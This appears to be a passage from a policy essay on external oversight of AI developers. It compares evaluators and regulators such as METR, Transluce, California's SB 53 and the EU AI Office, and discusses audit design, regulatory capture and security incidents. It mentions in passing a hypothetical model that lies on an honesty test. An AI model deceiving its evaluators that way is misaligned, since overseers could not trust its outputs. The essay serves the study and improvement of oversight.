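| METR team at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | Access like an employee's | Anthropic can redact but not veto | METR publishes; Anthropic decides what to change |
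| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | No settled standard | No settled standard | Anthropic decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff; no payment | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can seek redactions; no results on internal-only models | A board committee receives the full report |
| California, under SB 53 | The state | Published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Developers can redact what they publish | Up to $1 million per violation |
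| EU AI Office | The EU | Documents and, on request, the model | The developer has no veto | Large fines; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

The evaluators with the most access cannot order changes, and the American officials who can impose penalties have much less access. Only the EU AI Office has both broad access and the power to impose serious penalties, but after four months it has little record to judge.

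### Why precise promises become a liability

A law that makes developers follow their own rules treats them unequally if some set stricter rules than others. Suppose two developers each release a model that lies in 60% of cases on an honesty test. The first had promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time, and the second had promised to "consider" the results. Only the first has broken the law, even though both did the same thing.

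The first developer's lawyers will probably advise it to remove the number. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. xAI would have been in this position over Grok Code Fast 1 if the law had been in force in August 2025.

No developer is known to have deleted a promise because of SB 53. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their more demanding commitments in voluntary documents, as one would expect if lawyers saw precise wording as a risk. Larger fines would make the problem worse, since breaking a specific promise would bring a larger penalty. Raising fines would be safe only if the law also set a minimum standard that every framework had to meet, or if developers needed someone else's consent to weaken a commitment.

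The EU's Code does part of this by requiring measurable capability tiers, though each developer still chooses where to set them. Governance rules, such as requiring developers to have an internal auditor, would be easier to set. So would a rule requiring them to regularly test every way of accessing a model that is supposed to have a filter.

### Reviews, standards and licensed regulators

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and say that California must improve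 the supply of evaluators and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

So far, oversight relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the state depends heavily on what developers, whistleblowers and journalists tell it.

Compliance reviews like those Anthropic already commissions are one way to fill the gap. The 2025 paper on third-party compliance reviews sets out choices that can make them stronger, such as who conducts them, which internal records and people the reviewer can consult, and how much the public learns. A review that used logs and private interviews could have settled the argument over whether Google tested its Deep Think upgrade before release.

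Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that checking compliance should come first. She argues that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for firm standards (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing their own hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as they can. Other researchers could then judge the investigators too, which would make it harder for a company to rely on an overly friendly one.

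Her argument is persuasive about loss of control, where nobody knows what an adequate test would be. It is weaker for simpler promises, such as keeping a filter on or running a test before a release, which an auditor could check today. Cotra's plan also depends on companies releasing the evidence, and six weeks after she published it, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered to her colleagues' assessment.

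The licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would have more authority than invited evaluators. Each developer would have to hire one, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did not achieve the required outcomes. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety.

But the scheme could also reward leniency, as happened with auditors in Gujarat, unless the government could tell a good regulator from a lax one. The government can recheck a pollution reading, but AI catastrophes may be so rare that lax and strict regulators would both have perfect records. The scheme would work better if the government assigned the regulators or tested a sample of their clients' safeguards itself.

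### Could the examiners be captured?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and already too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees.

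METR also disclosed in November that a member of the team assessing Anthropic had been discussing a job there and had turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

METR's published record does not suggest that developers have captured it. METR told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence was inadequate, and said in November that the company might have crossed a threshold. It also has funding from other sources, and says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But it still needs access from developers, which money cannot replace. Even an honest evaluator might choose not to press a small problem so that it keeps its access for a larger one.

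Gyges is more convincing about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and they can order it to change, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. A law that guaranteed examiners' access would remove much of the pressure on them to stay on good terms with the company, although friendships would remain. Rotating the examiners, which mining inspectorates could also have done with their staff, would reduce that problem but lose some of the knowledge they had worked to gain.

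Developers have good reason to protect trade secrets, and every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

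This is a good reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices, as Transluce will, but it does not justify keeping findings from everyone. A rival could exploit details of how Anthropic trains its models, but a government official bound to secrecy could read them without helping one. Redacted public reports would be less troubling if a regulator always received the full version.

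Finding enough qualified examiners may be harder. METR's November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to examine one question at one company. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence. Finding qualified examiners and keeping them independent are connected problems, because the people who understand frontier models have mostly worked at AI companies or could take jobs at one.

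*Trust but Verify* illustrates how small the field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53. An adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works for Transluce. The report discloses these ties, and none of them is improper. But when Illinois starts requiring annual audits, there may be too few people who are both expert and independent. General auditing firms would then probably do the audits the way they know best, by checking documents.

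More examiners could also produce more ritualism. By 2028 a large developer may have to satisfy three American states and the EU while hosting several teams of evaluators. If each regulator and evaluation team wants its own records, safety staff will spend their time preparing evidence of their work. Coal miners under that kind of pressure gave the auditors their forms and carried on mining.

The evidence from the mines suggests choosing checks that take little staff time and are hard to pass with paperwork alone. It does not suggest that developers should face fewer checks, since the best mines enforced accountability strictly. An unannounced test message, of the kind that would have exposed Anthropic's missing filters, requires no forms. If a filter fails to block the message, the team responsible needs the time and authority to fix the fault before returning to the next launch.
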